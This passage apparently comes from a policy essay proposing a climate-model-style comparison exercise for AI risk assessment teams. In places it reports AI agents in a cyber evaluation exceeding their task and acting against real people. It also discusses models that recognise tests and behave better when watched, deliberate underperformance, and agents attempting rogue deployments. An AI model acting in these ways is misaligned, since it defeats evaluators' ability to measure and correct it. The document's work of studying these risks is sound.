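The organizers fix everything in the table. For the misuse scenario, each team estimates how many attacks the criminals attempt, how often they get useful help from the AI system despite its safeguards, and how likely each step of the attack is to succeed. For the loss-of-control scenario, the team estimates whether the agents would try to start a rogue deployment, whether they could, and whether the reviewers would miss it for a week. Each team also chooses the structure of its risk model. Competent assessors disagree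 on these questions, so they correspond to the cloud formulas that CMIP leaves to the modelling groups.

The safeguards field needs two versions. One assumes identical safeguards for every developer, so differences in the results come from the AI systems and the teams. The other uses each developer's own safeguards, which makes the results closer to the actual risk but harder to explain. Suppose the teams estimate the risk from each of two systems at 1 in 500 under common safeguards, but at 1 in 5,000 for the first and 1 in 1,000 for the second under the developers' own. The systems are then equally dangerous in themselves, and the first developer has better safeguards. CMIP7 has two versions of its Medium scenario for a similar reason.

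Choosing a baseline is difficult because ordinary criminals now use AI too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) leaves open whether developers should compare a new AI system with a fixed baseline or with whatever is already available. A moving baseline can hide a steady increase. Suppose criminals succeed 5% of the time without AI, and three successive AI systems raise this to 7%, 9% and 11%. Each system adds only 2 percentage points to the previous rate, so none would exceed a 3-point limit, even though the third raises the rate 6 points above the original 5%. The drawback of a fixed baseline is that a cautious developer may hold back a system while its competitors release similar ones. But a fixed baseline is better for a comparison exercise because it stays the same in every round.

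A no-AI baseline will become harder to measure as more attackers use AI in ways that outsiders can't see. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually have to recruit people and measure their performance. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments Technical Report* (2025) describes such a test, in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps with and without the AI system. The organizers could commission one such study and give the result to every team.

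Before making any estimates, the teams should also show that they read the scenario the same way, as European banks do in their yearly comparison. An AI exercise could begin with a few questions that have definite answers. For example, does an attack count if the company restores its data from backups but loses $120,000 in sales? According to the table, it does, because the criminals locked the data and the loss exceeded $100,000. If a team answered no, the organizers could correct the misreading before it affected an estimate.

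Two scenarios cover only a small part of what could go wrong. Jackson and colleagues warn that even a larger set would probably give a lower bound on the total risk. The results would be suitable for comparing teams and AI systems, but their sum would not measure a developer's overall risk.

### Tests that the AI system may recognize

Every team needs evidence about what the AI systems can do and how they behave, but if each team ran its own tests, dangerous tests would multiply. During a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, AI agents with internet access went beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. The institute reported this in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the institute then tightened internet controls, began monitoring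 evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the beginning of October.

For hazardous tests, one well-secured organization should therefore run them once and share the results with all the teams. Sharing results also removes a source of difference unrelated to judgement. In the 2024 pilot, for example, two institutes' software extracted answers differently. But a fault in a shared test would affect every estimate. The teams could reduce this danger by also running their own harmless tests.

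AI systems can also recognize that they are being tested, a problem with no counterpart in climate research. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Neo Research found that Chinese systems including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

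An AI system may or may not behave differently when it suspects a test. If it behaves better, evaluators can greatly underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it suspects nothing and in 0.1% when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation tasks. Evaluators would measure a rate of 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 1%, or about 0.14%. If the system suspected nothing in real use, its rate there would be 1%, about seven times as high.

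Cross-assessment does not correct this, because every team that used the test would underestimate the risk from the same system, and their estimates would still agree. In the example with three developers, suppose system C recognizes tests and the others don't, and this lowers every team's estimate for C by 0.5. C's average falls from −2.8 to −3.3, which makes the most dangerous system appear to be the safest.

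The organizers could require evaluators to report, with every result, the share of cases in which the system showed signs of suspecting a test, and to give separate results for the cases in which it didn't. But a system may suspect a test without mentioning it. Evidence of suspicion comes partly from the reasoning text that the system writes before it acts, and evaluators can't count on that text remaining informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

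A better reply is to divide the loss-of-control estimate in two:

P(rogue deployment) = P(agents try) × P(success if they try)

Whether the AI system recognizes a test mostly affects the first factor. To estimate the second, evaluators can instruct the system to get past the safeguards, so they do not need to catch it misbehaving on its own. The system could still deliberately underperform, but the result would depend less on whether the test looked real. Teams could then compare their second factors with some confidence and treat the first as much less certain. Records of what agents have done in ordinary use would help estimate the first factor, since those agents were not being tested.

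### Estimates with few outcomes to check

An insurer can compare its estimates of flood risk with records of past floods, but no such record exists for catastrophic AI misuse or loss of control. Even data on ordinary cybercrime are poor. Jackson and colleagues note that sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause, and that public lists of software flaws usually do not record whether AI helped to find or exploit them.

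The most useful reply is to check the parts of a risk model that can be tested against observed outcomes. Catastrophes are too rare for this, but researchers can measure how often employees open a fraudulent email, or how long a company takes to notice an intruder. The organizers could ask teams to estimate a few such quantities, with answers that only the organizers know or that will become known within a year. A team that did badly on these questions would deserve less trust on the others. A good score would be weaker evidence, because skill at predicting common events may not carry over to rare ones.

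Teams can also test how sensitive their results are to each assumption, for example by doubling the criminals' budget. If the final estimate hardly changes, an error in the budget matters little, but if it changes tenfold, that assumption deserves more research. Jackson and colleagues recommend such checks but acknowledge that the checks show only whether a risk model is stable and consistent, not whether it is right.

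When comparing teams' results, the intermediate estimates matter more than the overall probability. One team might estimate a 1 in 10 chance that agents would attempt a rogue deployment and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the attempt would succeed. Another might reverse the two numbers. Both would publish an overall probability of 1 in 10,000, but the first team would focus on changing what the AI system tries to do, and the second on improving the safeguards.

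The organizers would therefore need a short list of quantities that every team reports, whatever the structure of its risk model. For cyberattacks, they could use the steps in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue that SaferAI used. Jackson and colleagues say no equivalent exists for loss of control, so the organizers would have to write one.

Teams should also report how they combined the steps. Many risk models treat the steps as independent, but an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at the rest. Suppose a team thinks a system is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success at each of three steps, or weak, with a 10% chance at each. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But a strong system completes all three steps 72.9% of the time and a weak one 0.1% of the time, so the correct answer is 36.5%. Two teams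 with identical beliefs about every step could therefore publish totals that differ by a factor of about three.

This is hard to correct for in a large risk model because any two quantities might be linked. Five quantities form ten pairs, and ten quantities form 45. This is a good reason to keep the risk models in a first exercise small.

Specialists are scarce, and some teams will want to simulate them with AI systems. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn of a circular argument, because the tools estimating the risk use the same technology as the systems being assessed. If every team used the same AI system, their estimates would also agree because they came from the same source, regardless of the actual risk. A sensible rule would let teams use simulated specialists only alongside human ones and require them to publish both sets of estimates.

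### AI systems replaced within months

CMIP can take years over one round because it will still be modeling the same planet at the end. In March, Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a six-month exercise could describe AI systems that developers had already replaced twice.

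The measurements also become less certain as AI systems improve. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the length at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. This was about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the system could already do most of the tasks in the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November METR researchers were still finding rapid progress that was getting harder to measure. Two teams could choose values at opposite ends of the same interval. The organizers should therefore fix a central value for one set of estimates and let the teams choose their own values for another.

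Assessing the company as a whole can keep results useful for longer. METR planned its loss-of-control assessments this way in 2025, partly by extrapolating from the evidence it had instead of starting again with each new AI system. This approach suits the loss-of-control scenario because a company's monitoring and security probably change more slowly than its AI systems. It suits misuse less well because criminals may gain a new ability on the day a system is released.

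For misuse, teams could estimate the risk at several levels of ability before they know which system has reached which level. If a team puts the chance of a successful attack at 5%, 8% and 20% for systems at three levels, someone only has to test which level a new system has reached to get its estimate. SaferAI's specialists worked in roughly this way. The levels must extend well beyond present systems, however, or new systems will soon reach the top of the scale, as they did with Cybench.

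The reference AI system should also stay the same from one round to the next. If a team put it at −3.0 last year and −2.5 this year, without any change in the scenario, the team has changed its mind or its methods. Without this check, a reader could conclude that a new generation of AI systems is more dangerous when the team has only become more pessimistic. A new reference system would eventually have to replace the old one, and the teams should assess both in at least one round so that earlier and later results can be compared.

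### Secret and hazardous evidence

Anyone can download the output of a CMIP run, but assessors of AI systems often need facts that a developer will not release. Pouget and colleagues warn that commercial competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest may affect which facts developers share. When Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the autumn assessment, METR found that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information.

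A comparison can work with less disclosure than a full risk report, because readers mainly need the estimates. Teams could examine the confidential evidence at the developer's offices and publish only their numbers and a short explanation. Readers could not check the evidence, but they would see whether two teams that had examined it reached similar answers. The teams could publish most of their evidence and reasoning about the reference AI system, which anyone can download. Readers who found a team's public work careless would have reason to doubt its confidential work.

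The organizers should also ask all developers for the same list of information, so that a developer can't choose only the facts that favour it. Everyone could then see if a company left an item blank. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a starting point for the list on loss of control. It proposes a common format, designed to satisfy three sets of regulations, for reports on how companies use AI systems internally.

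Some details are too dangerous to publish, no matter who owns them. Estimates for each step of a ransomware attack add little to what criminals already know, because the steps are in a public catalogue. The same estimates for a biological weapon might show attackers where they most need help. For biological weapons, the organizers could publish the spread between teams, say a factor of 30, and share the estimates for each step only with people who have permission to see them. The main purpose of the exercise is to find out why teams disagree, and outsiders couldn't do that without the estimates for each step. This is another reason to begin with cybercrime.

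### Assessors with something to gain

A developer gains if its own AI system looks safe. In the example with three developers, suppose developer A lowers the estimate for its own system from −2.7 to −3.3, a fourfold reduction. For systems B and C, its team's estimates are still 0.5 higher than those of developer B's team and 1.0 higher than those of developer C's team. Those two teams put system A at −3.2 and −3.7. Adding the usual differences to their estimates gives −2.7 in both cases, so developer A's figure is 0.6 too low.

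This check needs at least three teams. With only two developers, the table could show that one of them had favoured its own system, but not which one. Even with three, the gap could have several causes. Developer A might have favoured its own system or exaggerated the danger of both rival systems, or it might know something about its own safeguards that the others do not. The gap is a reason to ask developer A for its evidence, but it is not proof of bias by itself.

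The organizers could reduce such bias by collecting all the estimates before anyone sees the others. Outside teams should not depend on a developer for money or future access, although few evaluators meet that standard today. Developers might also prepare their AI systems for a scenario they know in advance, as they can for a public test. To detect this, the organizers could publish the main scenario but withhold a variant with a different kind of victim or different permissions until the developers have submitted their systems. If a system did much better on the published version, preparation would be a likely explanation.

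The exercise would also need an organizer that the participants accept. Pouget and colleagues considered the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council as possible organizers of a yearly scientific report on advanced AI. They thought the institutes faced an uncertain future, the OECD left out too many countries, and the council had weaker funding. The institutes have since run joint tests, which gives them the most relevant experience for this exercise, though they would need developers' permission to examine unreleased systems.

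These rules would not help much if a developer could quietly withdraw after seeing an unfavourable result. Banks in the European exercise can't do this. In a voluntary exercise, the organizers could publish the list of participants at the start and leave an empty row in the table for any developer that dropped out.
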